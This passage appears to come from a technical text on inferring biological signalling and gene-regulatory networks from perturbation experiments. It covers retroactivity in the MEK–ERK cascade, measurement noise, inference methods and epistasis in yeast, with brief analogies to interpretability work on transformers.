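MEK must bind ERK to phosphorylate it, and the resulting complex contains a molecule from each module. In the model of the experiment, the phosphatase acts only on free MEK, so MEK keeps its phosphate groups while it is bound to ERK. An increase in unphosphorylated ERK therefore produces more of the complex and reduces the amount of free phosphorylated MEK, but increases the total amount of phosphorylated MEK.

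Adding ERK directly increases the amount of unphosphorylated ERK, and adding PTP increases it by removing phosphate from the ERK already there. Both perturbations therefore raise MEK's output, but they move ERK's output in opposite directions.

A numerical example shows how this produces two different networks. Suppose that each of the seven substances in the model is present at one unit: free MEK and free ERK, each with and without phosphate, free PTP, the MEK–ERK complex and the ERK–PTP complex. The totals are then three units of MEK, four of ERK and two of PTP. These amounts are invented, but together with the model's reactions they determine how the steady state responds to small additions:

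| Change per unit added | adding ERK | adding PTP |
|---|---|---|
| free unphosphorylated ERK | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| MEK–ERK complex | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| free phosphorylated MEK | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| all phosphorylated MEK (MEK's output) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| all phosphorylated ERK (ERK's output) | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| inferred effect of ERK on MEK | 0.17 | −0.20 |

With these amounts, the two perturbations affect MEK identically. The inferred links differ only because the calculation divides 0.09 by a positive number in one case and a negative number in the other.

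The amount of complex depends on how much unphosphorylated ERK is available, which is total ERK minus phosphorylated ERK, so total ERK appears in the MEK module's steady-state equation. If an experimenter could add a unit of ERK while holding ERK's output fixed, MEK's output would still rise by 0.20. The insulation condition does not allow this direct effect. The observed rise of 0.09 is the sum of the direct 0.20 and an effect of −0.20 × 0.55 = −0.11 through ERK's output, but modular response analysis attributes the entire 0.09 to ERK's output.

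PTP affects MEK only by changing ERK's output, so perturbing PTP gives the correct link of −0.20 for these outputs. In *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity*, Lill and colleagues (2019) therefore call the apparent activation a false positive. Measuring only free phosphorylated MEK would not have removed the contradiction, because in the example that quantity falls under both perturbations and both signs would flip.

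### Retroactivity

The remaining −0.20 comes from retroactivity, the load that a downstream part places on an upstream one. The system's only regulatory link runs forward, from MEK to ERK, but ERK occupies some of the MEK, and the amount it occupies changes when ERK gains or loses phosphate. *High rates of fuel consumption are not required by insulating motifs* (Deshpande and Ouldridge, 2017) describes retroactivity as a breakdown of modularity in which coupling to a downstream network sends a signal back upstream.

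Okada and Mochizuki (2017), in *Sensitivity and Network Topology in Chemical Reaction Systems*, compared models of the cascade with and without the complex. They assumed little about reaction speeds except that each reaction goes faster when there is more of the substances it uses up. In the model without the complex, phosphorylated MEK speeds up the phosphorylation of ERK without binding it, and changing total ERK affects nothing upstream. In the model with the complex, every perturbation affects every substance, and changing total ERK or total PTP gives the same contradictory signs. The paradox therefore does not depend on special values of the rate constants.

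They also give a way to detect insulation by counting. For a group of substances and all the reactions whose speeds they affect, the count is the number of reactions, minus the number of substances, minus the number of independent cycles (combinations of reactions that leave every amount unchanged), plus the number of conserved totals that include any of the substances. If the count is zero, changes inside the group do not affect anything outside it.

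In the model without the complex, ERK has four reactions, three forms, two cycles and one conserved total, so the count is 4 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 0. In the model with the complex, the ERK side has six reactions, five substances and three cycles. It also has three conserved totals, because the complex brings in total MEK as well as total ERK and total PTP. The count is 6 − 5 − 3 + 3 = 1, so the guarantee of insulation no longer holds.

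Experiments have also demonstrated retroactivity in a protein-modification cycle, in signalling networks and in gene transcription (cited in *Modular Bond-graph Modelling and Analysis of Biomolecular Systems*, 2015). Sepulchre, Merajver and Ventura studied two linked signalling cycles theoretically in *Retroactive Signaling in Short Signaling Pathways* (2012). They worked out when the upstream cycle responds to changes in the downstream protein's total amount or in its phosphatase, the same two perturbations that Prabakaran and colleagues applied to ERK.

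A biochemical circuit can also contain parts that insulate its modules from one another. Deshpande and Ouldridge found that simple insulating circuits can suppress retroactivity without using much fuel if they couple only weakly to the upstream system. But weak coupling makes the signal more vulnerable to leak reactions and may prevent it from following rapid changes, so we can't assume that a cell has insulated its modules well.

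### Choosing better perturbations or better outputs

The simplest remedy is to keep the original outputs and use only perturbations that each act inside a single module. Lill and colleagues show that perturbations of the ERK module include changing the amount of PTP or the rates at which it binds, releases and dephosphorylates ERK. Those of the MEK module include changing total MEK or the rates at which MEK gains and loses phosphate. One perturbation of each module is enough to recover both the activation of ERK by MEK and the load that ERK places on MEK. Changing how fast MEK and ERK bind or separate does not work because it acts directly on both modules.

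Often the biologist can't choose freely, since the usual tools, such as small interfering RNAs, change how much of a protein is present. Lill and colleagues therefore propose changing the definition of the module's output instead. Let m be the amount of free phosphorylated MEK, c the amount of complex and M the total MEK. At a steady state, MEK gains and loses phosphate at equal rates:

k₁(M − m − c) = k₂m.

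Here k₁ and k₂ are the rate constants for adding and removing phosphate. Collecting the terms gives

m + ac = aM, where a = k₁/(k₁ + k₂).

The weighted sum on the left depends only on total MEK and the two rate constants. Adding ERK lowers m and raises c, and with this weight the two changes cancel. In the example, a is 0.5, so the sum changes by −0.09 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0 under either perturbation. If the investigator uses the weighted sum as MEK's output, both perturbations give zero direct effect of ERK on MEK.

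Lill and colleagues recalculate the links for many values of a from one set of measurements, so the investigator doesn't need to know k₁ or k₂. In their simulations, the link from ERK to MEK crosses zero at the correct weight as a increases, while the link from MEK to ERK stays positive. They take such a sign change as evidence that a link comes only from binding.

Redefining the output also changes which perturbations are valid. Perturbing total ERK becomes valid, but perturbing k₁ or k₂ no longer is, because they now enter the ERK module's equation through the weight. For example, changing RAF's activity, which alters k₁, is valid with the original outputs but not with the weighted ones.

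The two remedies give different values for the effect of ERK on MEK, −0.20 and zero, and both are correct because they define the output differently. The diagram with −0.20 shows the load as a link, while the diagram with zero includes it in the MEK module. A researcher who wants to know which proteins regulate which would prefer the zero, but one who wants to predict how a drug changes the total amount of phosphorylated MEK needs to include the load.

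The weighted output requires measuring free phosphorylated MEK and the MEK–ERK complex separately after each perturbation. A biologist can measure the first with an antibody against phosphorylated MEK, and the second with co-immunoprecipitation, in which an antibody pulls one protein out of the sample along with whatever is attached to it. Relative changes are sufficient. Co-immunoprecipitation can also indicate beforehand whether binding is a problem, which it is when the complex contains a substantial share of either protein.

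Lill and colleagues tested the approach on simulated three-level cascades. With the standard outputs, a cascade with no regulatory feedback appeared to have links running back up the cascade. Using the weighted outputs removed all of these links. The approach also recovered a real feedback from the third level to the first.

Feedback between neighbouring levels was harder to recover because binding and regulation affect the same pair of modules. Regulation moves the free kinase and the complex in the same direction, whereas binding moves them in opposite directions. If binding dominates, some weight will cancel the total effect, and a real but weak regulatory link disappears along with the load. In the simulations, strong positive feedback from the third level to the second remained detectable, but weak feedback did not.

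The method also has trouble when one kinase activates several downstream modules, since no single set of weights removes all the loads at once. Lill and colleagues suggest making the unwanted links as small as possible. Doing so left the regulatory links qualitatively similar across perturbations. A similar problem arises when proteins from different pathways compete to bind the same partner. In cascades where one enzyme inhibits the next, the investigator must know which protein in the complex is the enzyme and which is its target. All this evidence is from simulations, most without measurement noise, although Lill and colleagues report that the new outputs did not make the results much more sensitive to noise.

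Prabakaran and colleagues concluded from their experiment that the picture of signalling as a set of activating and inhibiting links is "seriously misleading", and they called for a fundamental rethinking of inference methods. The analysis by Lill and colleagues supports a much narrower claim, that the calculation is sound when its insulation condition holds. The failure is still serious in practice, because changing a protein's amount is a standard way to perturb a cell and can violate the condition without leaving any sign in the table.

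### Perturbing the same module in two ways

A second perturbation of the same module can serve as a check, but it cannot fill a gap in the data, because valid perturbations of one module give proportional columns. In the example, adding ERK changes the outputs of MEK and ERK by 0.09 and 0.55, and adding PTP changes them by 0.09 and −0.45. Neither column is a multiple of the other, so at least one of the perturbations must have acted outside the ERK module.

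The same check works for any number of modules. If two small perturbations of one module imply different links among the others, either the module's boundary is in the wrong place or one perturbation missed its target. The columns alone are not enough to determine which. Noise can also cause a mismatch, as can perturbations too large for the linear approximation, so the experimenter should compare the mismatch with the measurement error and repeat the test with weaker doses.

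Agreement is less informative if the two perturbations work in the same way. Two different small interfering RNAs against ERK would both reduce total ERK and produce the same false activation of MEK. A better test pairs a change in the protein's amount with a change in the enzyme that deactivates it. Drugs need the same care because their effects can spread beyond the intended target, as *Kinase inhibitors can produce off-target effects and activate linked pathways by retroactivity* (Wynn, Ventura and colleagues, 2011) describes.

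The PC12 experiment in the previous section reduced the total amounts of Raf, MEK and ERK, so its coefficients may contain this error. If binding had the same effect in those cells as in the test tube, it would have made the estimated effect of ERK on MEK more positive. Santos and colleagues found a negative effect under both growth factors, so the error could have made the inhibition look weaker but not created it.

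### An analogy with the residual stream

Retroactivity has no literal counterpart within a single pass through a transformer, because later components cannot affect earlier ones. But sharing the residual stream can leave a module poorly insulated in a loosely analogous way. If a researcher defines a module's output as the strength of some pattern in the stream, a head outside the module may also add to that pattern. Ablating that head then changes the module's measured output even if every component in the module behaves as before. Recording each component's contribution before it is added to the stream avoids this error, much as measuring the complex separately does for MEK.

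The check for proportional columns carries over less well to neural networks. An attention head outputs a vector, so two ablations can change its output in different directions and produce different downstream responses even if the module's boundary is correct. The check suits a single neuron better because its output is one number. But different kinds of ablation can give different results even for the same neurons, perhaps only because the response is non-linear.

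## How measurement noise distorts an inferred pathway

The examples so far used exact numbers, but two laboratory readings of the same protein rarely agree. Biologists often read protein levels from a Western blot, on which antibodies mark each protein as a band. In *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods*, Thomaseth, Fey and colleagues (2018) simulated such readings to see how far the errors distort the links that modular response analysis infers. Because they wrote the equations for the simulated cells, they could compare every estimate with the true link.

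### Ten thousand simulated experiments

They used two pathways, each with three nodes and a negative feedback. One is the Raf–MEK–ERK cascade, in which ERK inhibits Raf. In the other, which is part of the cell's response to DNA damage, ATM activates p53, p53 activates MDM2, and MDM2 speeds up the breakdown of p53. The steady state of the Raf–MEK–ERK cascade changes almost in proportion to the perturbation. The p53 model contains switch-like reactions, so its steady state responds strongly non-linearly.

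Each simulated reading z distorts the true level x in two ways:

z = xη + ε.

The factor η varies by about 10% (its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.1), and ε is a background error with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the model's units. Thomaseth and colleagues chose these values as plausible for Western blots. They lowered the amount of a protein by 50%, drew 10,000 noisy versions of the measurements, and converted each pair of readings into a total response:

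R = 2(z_perturbed − z_control)/(z_perturbed + z_control).

Thomaseth and colleagues then solved the equations of modular response analysis for each version. The readings and the total responses had roughly bell-shaped distributions, but the estimated links had much heavier tails. They measured the tails with the medcouple, a statistic that is robust to extreme values. Applied to one side of a distribution, it is 0.2 for a bell curve and 0.5 for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. The values were close to 0.2 for the readings and total responses, and considerably higher for the links.

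The width of the middle half of the estimates barely changed during the calculation, so most of the simulated experiments gave reasonable links. But a minority gave very wrong ones, and a biologist with a single dataset can't tell whether its links are reasonable. A few outliers dominate the average and standard deviation of such estimates, which makes both unreliable. The ranges that Santos and colleagues gave for the PC12 cells are less sensitive to outliers because they contain the middle 68% of the recalculated values.

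### Dividing by a number close to zero

The heavy tails come from the step that solves the equations. Suppose that kinases A and B strongly activate each other, and each acts on a third protein, C, with strength 0.5. With invented numbers, perturbing A changes A, B and C by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9, and perturbing B changes all three by 0.8. Writing a and b for the unknown links from A and B to C, the equations are

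0.9 = 1.0a + 0.8b (perturbing A),

0.8 = 0.8a + 0.8b (perturbing B).

The solution for b is a fraction:

b = (1.0 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9)/(1.0 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.08/0.16 = 0.5.

Now suppose that the experimenter measures everything correctly except B's response to its own perturbation:

| Measured response of B | Error | Link from A | Link from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | +20% | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.88 | +10% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
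| 0.80 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.72 | −10% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | −15% | −0.70 | 2.00 |
| 0.64 | −20% | no solution | no solution |
| 0.60 | −25% | 2.50 | −2.00 |

An upward error of 20% halves the link from B, and a downward error of 10% doubles it. A downward error of 15% reverses the sign of the link from A, while one of 25% reverses the sign of the link from B instead. The denominator of the fraction, called the determinant, measures how differently A and B respond to the two perturbations. It is only 0.16 here because A and B rise together whichever one the experimenter perturbs, so a modest error can make it zero or negative.

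This also explains the shape of the tails. The chance that a noisy determinant lands within a small distance of zero is proportional to that distance. The chance that an estimate exceeds a large value t therefore falls only as 1/t. Doubling t only halves the chance, whereas in a bell curve the chance would fall much more.

Some tables are less sensitive to measurement error. In the earlier Raf–MEK–ERK example, measuring ERK's response to its own perturbation 20% too low changes the inferred feedback to Raf only from −0.5 to −0.56. A matrix's condition number, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, limits how much a relative error can grow in solving the equations. It is about 18 for A and B, but below 3 for the equations that give the inputs to Raf.

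Large tables can have much higher condition numbers. Hillerton, Seçilmiş and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and accurate gene regulatory network inference by normalized least squares regression*, examined knockdown data on about 600 to 700 genes in each of two human cancer cell lines and found condition numbers of 824 and 665. Ordinary least squares assigned the strongest influence to the genes whose levels had changed least, because inverting the table turns very small numbers into very large ones. Some genes appeared to regulate up to 140 others. When Hillerton and colleagues rescaled the estimates so that every gene had the same total influence, no gene appeared to regulate more than 15 others. Nobody knows the true network in these cells, and a cell with a few master regulators would violate the assumption of equal influence, but a gene that barely responds to anything is unlikely to be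 one of them.

### How strongly to perturb

Modular response analysis assumes infinitesimal perturbations, but the smallest perturbations give the worst results when the readings are noisy. If two readings each have an error of 10%, their ratio has an error of about 14%. If a module's output falls in proportion to the level of its protein, a 25% knockdown changes the output by about twice this error on a logarithmic scale, a 50% knockdown by about five times, and an 80% knockdown by about eleven times.

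Thomaseth and colleagues compared these three knockdowns with an increase to 150% of the normal amount. The spread of the estimates was smallest for the 80% knockdown and grew rapidly as the perturbations became weaker. The increase gave estimates about as widely spread as those from the 25% knockdown, probably because the cascade was already close to saturation.

They also scored whole networks by ranking the links by estimated strength and moving a threshold down the list, counting a link as correct only if its sign was right. A perfect network scores 1. Guessing scores 0.25 on average, rather than the usual 0.5 for this kind of curve, because a guess gets the sign right only half the time. The 80% knockdown gave good networks at both intermediate and high noise. The 50% knockdown did very well at intermediate noise but declined more as noise increased, and the two weakest perturbations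 did worse in every setting.

Strong perturbations can make estimates inaccurate. In the p53 model, the typical estimate under an 80% knockdown was far from the true value because the linear approximation no longer held. Thomaseth and colleagues still preferred strong perturbations for this model, arguing that a biologist who wants the structure of a network needs to get the sign of each interaction right more than its strength.

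Sarmah, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Network inference from perturbation time course data*, seem to give the opposite advice. They simulated 16 versions of the feed-forward loop, a common pattern in which gene 1 regulates gene 3 both directly and through gene 2, and fitted a model to the time courses. They misclassified links in 5 of the 16 networks when they inhibited each gene completely in turn, even without noise, but classified every link correctly when they inhibited each gene by 50%.

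When gene 3 needs both genes 1 and 2, the failures occur because eliminating either gene gives the same result whether gene 1 acts on gene 3 directly or only through gene 2. Eliminating gene 1 also eliminates gene 2, so gene 3 stays off. Eliminating gene 2 alone also keeps gene 3 off.

A small calculation puts both findings on one scale. Let gene 2's level equal gene 1's, and let gene 3's level be the product of the two, with all three starting at 1. The true direct link from gene 1 to gene 3 then has strength 1. Halving gene 1 lowers gene 3 to 0.25, whereas halving gene 2 lowers it only to 0.5, and the difference reveals the direct link. The table gives the estimate from the response formula above, with the approximate error that noise adds if every ratio of perturbed to control has an independent error of 14%:

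| Knockdown | Estimated direct link without noise | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A 25% knockdown gives nearly the right strength on average, but the noise is larger than the link's strength. An 80% knockdown underestimates the strength by more than half, yet the estimate is over three times its error, so its sign is fairly reliable. Complete knockout removes the link from the results, because all the falling levels reach zero and the formula gives −2 for each. In this example, 50% is the best of the four knockdowns for estimating strength, and 80% is the best for detecting that a link exists. A constant background error would favour weaker knockdowns, since an 80% knockdown of gene 1 leaves gene 3 at only 4% of its normal level.

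The two sets of simulations are compatible because Thomaseth and colleagues' strongest knockdown left a fifth of the protein, and Sarmah and colleagues compared complete with partial inhibition only on noise-free data. Sarmah and colleagues also stress that a partial perturbation need not be small. With 50% inhibition and noise, they still recovered the feed-forward loops well. The area under the ordinary ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of links, was 0.99 when the signal was ten times the noise and 0.92 when it was twice the noise.

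The best dose varies between systems. Borg and colleagues perturbed rate constants in a six-node kinase model, and without noise the error was larger after a 50% decrease than after a 50% increase. Noise of only 1% of the average concentration made perturbations of 1% useless. Stronger perturbations reduced the error at first, then increased it as the model departed from linearity, so they chose increases of 50%. An experimenter can't know the best dose without knowing how the cell responds, which is a reason to try two or three. A strong perturbation can also push a bistable system, such as the NGF-treated PC12 cells, from one steady state to another, which the theory does not cover.

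### Controls and replicates

Thomaseth and colleagues also asked whether each perturbation needs its own unperturbed control. Sharing one control makes the errors in the responses correlated, because an error in measuring the control shifts every response calculated from it. In the simulations this correlation made no marked difference to the inferred links, so they recommend the shared control, which requires fewer measurements.

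They recommend averaging the total responses across replicates first, then solving the equations once. With three replicates of a simulated 80% knockdown, the medcouples for all the links in the cascade fell below 0.3, close to the value for a normal distribution. Going from three replicates to six brought much less improvement. Averaging first works because it brings the determinant closer to its true value before the division. If the links were calculated separately for each replicate and then averaged, one bad replicate could dominate the result. The error from non-linearity stayed the same regardless of the number of replicates.

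These recommendations assume that errors are independent from one measurement to the next. However, in *Experimental noise cutoff boosts inferability of transcriptional networks in large-scale gene-deletion studies*, Blum, Heramvand and colleagues (2018) found that variation among 748 biological replicates of normal yeast was correlated across genes, perhaps because growth conditions differed slightly. The replicates also differed much more from one another than repeated measurements of the same sample did. Measuring one culture three times would not average out such variation, and a single shared control could carry its own deviations into the whole table. Thomaseth and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested their advice on experimental data.

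### Fitting the equations instead of solving them

When there are more measurements than unknowns, no set of links satisfies every equation exactly, so the investigator looks for the set that fits best. This can greatly improve the estimates, even in a tiny network. Sarmah and colleagues tried to infer the links between two nodes from time courses in which the signal was ten times the noise. When they solved for the links directly, the estimates varied over a range more than ten times the size of the true values. Fitting a model to the complete time courses recovered the network accurately.

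Borg and colleagues rewrote modular response analysis as a multilinear regression to get past the limit of about ten nodes. Each node's fit includes one equation for every replicate of every perturbation that does not act directly on that node, so it can combine knockouts and knockdowns. They tested the method on simulated gene networks from DREAM4, a public contest in network inference. The classical calculation did reasonably well on 10-gene networks with knockout data, but was close to guessing on 10-gene networks with knockdown data and on 100-gene networks with either. The best regression variant would have ranked third in the contest for 10 genes and first for 100. The regression kept its advantage on other simulated networks with up to 1,000 nodes.

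Part of this gain comes from extra data, because the classical method could use only the knockouts or only the knockdowns. Another part comes from deleting weak links. The simplest variant sets to zero every link whose strength is below the 25th percentile, and the best one adds links to the model step by step. About 80% of the possible links in the contest's networks were absent, so a method that removes links had a built-in advantage.

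Thomaseth and colleagues, by contrast, saw little benefit from regression over averaging in their three-node networks. Ordinary regression assumes that only the response on the left of each equation contains errors, but the responses on the right are just as noisy, and their errors tend to pull the estimated links towards zero. Total least squares allows for errors on both sides, but in their simulations its estimates were more sensitive to increasing noise. With three nodes and three replicates, regression also had little room to improve on averaging, because there were no surplus perturbations and few absent links to delete.

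Maximum likelihood methods search for the links that make the observed responses most probable, giving less weight to measurements with larger errors. They require a model of those errors and usually include a rule for deciding which links to keep. Lill and colleagues wrote in *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity* that these and other statistical variants had dealt successfully with noise in practical applications. But when Klinger and Blüthgen (2018) benchmarked a maximum likelihood variant in *Reverse engineering gene regulatory networks by modular response analysis*, it succeeded only on small, sparse networks. According to Borg and colleagues, the same variant would have ranked third in the ten-gene contest with knockout data but 25th with knockdown data. Biologists still use the approach for small systems, such as signalling in lymphoma cells (*Quantitative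 modeling of signaling in aggressive B cell lymphoma*).

### Assuming that most links are absent

The Bayesian variant by Santra and colleagues makes the sparsity assumption explicit. Each possible link has a switch. If the switch is off, the link's strength is exactly zero, and if it is on, the strength is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Before using any data, the method assumes that the chance of a link between two nodes most likely lies between about 10% and 57%. It then averages over many possible networks to find the probability that each switch is on.

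Santra and colleagues compared three variants on one DREAM4 network of each size, using the same knockout data. The table gives the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision–recall curve, which penalises false links more heavily when real ones are rare:

| Method | ROC, 10 genes | Precision–recall, 10 genes | ROC, 100 genes | Precision–recall, 100 genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
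| Total least squares | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

With ten genes, the Bayesian method has almost no advantage over total least squares, which assumes nothing about sparsity. The advantage appears with 100 genes, where there are many more false links to avoid. Even there, a precision–recall score of 0.14 means false links outnumber real ones over most of the ranking. The winner of the original contest scored 0.54 on this network.

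Assuming sparsity can also partly make up for missing perturbations. In a simulated kinase pathway with six modules, the Bayesian method did better than chance when only three were perturbed. But assuming sparsity doesn't always identify the right network, as the earlier example of the missing ERK knockdown showed. Santra and colleagues warn that the method also has trouble when different nodes respond in nearly the same way, as A and B do in the example above. The method gives only the probability that a link exists, so finding the link's sign and strength takes a further regression.

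### Discarding responses too small to trust

As in the earlier three-part chain, when A acts on C only through B, a noisy measurement of B can create a false direct link from A to C. Blum and colleagues therefore narrow the possible links before fitting. For each perturbed gene, they keep only the genes whose response clearly exceeds the variation among unperturbed replicates. They then look for direct links only among those genes, using an estimator that measurement noise does not bias when there are enough data.

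In simulated networks of 300 genes, with 10% noise and a quarter of the genes perturbed, this filter substantially improved their own method and brought Lasso, a standard regression method that penalises the total strength of the links, up to a comparable level. In DREAM3, an earlier round of the same contest, their method would have come second overall among 30. With 10% noise, recovering more than 80% of the links still required many replicates, even when every gene had been perturbed.

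The filter replaces a general preference for few links with the more specific assumption that a gene can pass on a signal only if its own response stands out from the noise. This assumption fails if feedback shrinks B's response below the cutoff but C is sensitive enough to react to what remains. The filter then removes B, and the link from A to C looks direct.

Seçilmiş, Hillerton and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering cancer gene regulation by accurate regulatory network inference from uninformative data*, go further and remove genes from the entire dataset. Starting with knockdowns of about 1,000 genes in nine human cell lines, they repeatedly delete the gene whose removal most improves the signal-to-noise ratio. In simulations based on these data, accuracy rose sharply once only about 50 genes remained. The networks inferred from the 50-gene subsets overlapped significantly with a database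 of known functional associations in five of the nine cell lines, compared with none for the networks inferred from the full data. The database does not record which gene acts on which, so the overlap cannot be used to check the directions of the inferred links. With 95% of the genes deleted, a link that appears direct may also pass through any of the deleted genes.

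## Double deletions and the modules of yeast

In the linear model of the earlier sections, the response to two simultaneous perturbations is the sum of the responses to each, so perturbing parts jointly can save experiments but can't reveal anything that single perturbations would miss. Living cells are different because their parts can stand in for one another. Michaut, Baryshnikova and colleagues (2011), in *Protein Complexes are Central in the Yeast Genetic Landscape*, note that about 80% of the genes in budding yeast are not essential for growth under standard laboratory conditions. Either the cell does not need such a gene under those conditions, or other genes compensate for its loss.

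Single deletions cannot distinguish between these two explanations, since both predict a response close to zero. Deleting two genes in the same cell can, because if each backs up the other, the cell survives the loss of either one but not of both. Attention heads in language models can back each other up in a similar way, so removing only one can hide its importance.

### Epistasis

Epistasis is the difference between the effect of two perturbations together and the effect expected from each alone. For growth, let W be a mutant's growth rate divided by that of normal cells, so that W is 1 for a normal cell and 0 for one that cannot grow. The epistasis between genes x and y is then

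e = W_xy − W_xW_y,

where W_x and W_y belong to the single mutants and W_xy to the double mutant. The product W_xW_y is the neutral expectation, meaning the growth expected if the two genes have nothing to do with each other. If one deletion always cuts growth to 90% of what it would otherwise be, and another cuts it to 80%, the two together should cut it to 72%.

Some invented numbers show the main cases:

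| Relation between the genes | W_x | W_y | Expected | Observed W_xy | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| backups for each other | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 | −0.93 |
| two steps in one pathway | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 | +0.21 |

The backups might be two enzymes that make the same amino acid by different routes. Losing one barely slows the cell's growth, but losing both kills it, so the epistasis is strongly negative. In the pathway, either deletion alone stops production completely, so adding the second has no further effect, and the double mutant grows better than the product predicts.

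### One sign between modules

Segrè, DeLuna and colleagues (2005), in *Modular epistasis in yeast metabolism*, asked whether epistasis follows a pattern at the level of whole modules. They simulated the growth of yeast after deleting each of 890 metabolic genes and every pair of them, nearly 400,000 double mutants in all. They used flux balance analysis, which Alzoubi, Desouki and Lercher (2019) describe in *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding*. A model lists the cell's chemical reactions and how much of each substance they consume and produce, and the computer searches for the reaction rates that yield the most new cell material. To simulate a deletion, the researcher sets the rates of the reactions that depend on the gene to zero.

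Segrè and colleagues put all the pairs on a common scale by dividing each e by the magnitude of an extreme value. For negative epistasis, this is the value e would have if the double mutant died. For positive epistasis, it is the value e would have if the double mutant grew as well as the slower single mutant. The backups in the table score −1 and the two pathway steps score +1. The simulated pairs fell into three distinct clusters, so each pair could be classed as negative, neutral or positive.

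They found that the interactions between any two modules all have the same sign, either negative or positive, and called such links monochromatic. This makes sense if each module does one job. When modules A and B are alternative routes to the same product, any break in A makes any break in B more harmful, so the interactions are negative. When B can only process what A supplies, a break that stops A means that breaks in B do no further harm, so the interactions are positive.

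Their algorithm uses the rule to find modules. Each gene starts in its own group, and the algorithm merges groups step by step, avoiding merges that would leave two groups connected by links of both signs. Suppose that genes p and q both interact negatively with r, while s interacts positively with r. The algorithm can merge p with q, but not p with s, because the group {p, s} would then have links of both signs to r. Since the rule restricts only the links between groups, p and q can join the same module without interacting with each other.

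The resulting modules were enriched for known functions, meaning that genes with the same recorded function fell into the same module more often than by chance. This shows that growth measurements alone can contain enough information to recover metabolic pathways. The result is weaker evidence about real cells, because biochemists had built those pathways into the simulated network.

Real yeast often departs from such simulations. Alzoubi and colleagues compared four simulation methods, including flux balance analysis, with measurements on about 72,000 gene pairs, of which 291 interacted negatively and 123 positively. All four methods missed more than two thirds of these interactions. When the four agreed on an interaction, they were right about only 9 of 46 predicted negative interactions and 12 of 121 predicted positive ones. A method that is wrong about most individual pairs can still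 be right about a general pattern, so the single-sign rule needed a separate test.

Michaut and colleagues tested it on measurements of 5.4 million gene pairs. They took biological processes from the Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions, instead of searching for modules, and compared the signs of the interactions between each pair of processes with what chance would produce. Only 0.27% of the connections between processes had a clear bias towards one sign, and even these didn't need to have the same sign throughout. They counted the connection between glycosylation (attaching sugars to proteins) and transfer RNA modification as positive, although it included 44 positive interactions and 29 negative ones.

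Despite this result, the rule could still hold for modules drawn differently. A recorded process such as DNA repair may contain several modules, whereas the algorithm of Segrè and colleagues draws module boundaries to satisfy the rule. Michaut and colleagues also found that the connections that do follow the rule depend largely on protein complexes, which are sets of proteins that bind together and work as a unit. When they removed all genes whose proteins belong to a complex, 98% of the single-sign connections disappeared. Removing the same number of other genes did not have this effect.

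### Twenty-three million double mutants

The largest test of gene pairs in yeast is by Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They used an automated system to cross mutant strains, constructed about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes, and estimated growth from colony size. A strain that lacks any of yeast's roughly 1,000 essential genes cannot be grown, so for most of these genes they used temperature-sensitive mutants, kept at a temperature where the protein works only partly.

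They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. According to the supplementary methods, the usual threshold was an e beyond ±0.08 with a p-value below 0.05, which means many of these interactions are weak. About 10,000 pairs of non-essential genes scored so negatively that Costanzo and colleagues considered the double mutants dead or nearly so. These pairs involve about 3,300 genes, over three times the number that are essential individually. A cell can survive without any one of these genes, but it dies or nearly dies if it also loses a particular partner gene.

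The map also shows that the sign of an interaction depends on how strongly the experimenter perturbs each gene. Among complexes made mostly of non-essential genes, 20 of 97 had mainly positive interactions between their members and 5 had mainly negative ones. This fits the pathway example, because removing one member already disables the complex. Among complexes made mostly of essential genes, about 80% had mainly negative interactions and none had mainly positive ones. Here each mutation only weakens the complex. If growth is 0.9 with half the normal amount of working complex and 0.5 with a quarter, two mutations that each halve the amount give e = 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31. A negative interaction can therefore mean that two genes compensate for each other's loss, or that both mutations weaken the same essential complex.

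Positive interactions between essential genes mostly have other causes. About 78% of them connected genes whose products appear to work in different compartments of the cell. Many involved the proteasome, which breaks down damaged proteins. A temperature-sensitive mutation often makes a protein unstable, and a weaker proteasome lets more of that protein survive. From follow-up experiments, Costanzo and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the proteasome's positive interactions arose because one mutation relieved the growth defect caused by the other. Insulation fails here as it did in the MEK–ERK experiment, because perturbing the proteasome directly changes the strength of the other perturbation.

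### Grouping genes by their interaction profiles

Costanzo and colleagues grouped genes by comparing their profiles, where a gene's profile is the list of its e values with all the other genes tested. Suppose that two complexes back each other up, and that a₁ and a₂ belong to one and b₁ to the other. Deleting either a₁ or a₂ makes the cell depend on b₁, so a₁ and a₂ have similar profiles, and grouping by profile puts them together as members of the same complex. Grouping genes that interact strongly would instead put a₁ and a₂ with b₁, because the strongest interactions are between genes in different complexes.

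They measured similarity with the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for profiles that rise and fall together exactly and about 0 for unrelated ones. Clustering at different levels of similarity gave a hierarchy:

| Correlation between profiles | What the clusters correspond to |
|---|---|
| above 0.4 | protein complexes and pathways |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | biological processes, such as DNA repair |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | compartments, such as the nucleus |

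One cluster, for example, contained the proteins that mark where DNA copying begins, and another contained a DNA repair pathway. At a lower level of similarity, these two joined three others in a larger cluster for making and repairing DNA. The hierarchy included only the roughly 1,000 genes with at least one very similar partner, so it describes the part of the map where the signal is clearest. About 1,000 other genes had few interactions, and their profiles contained little information about function.

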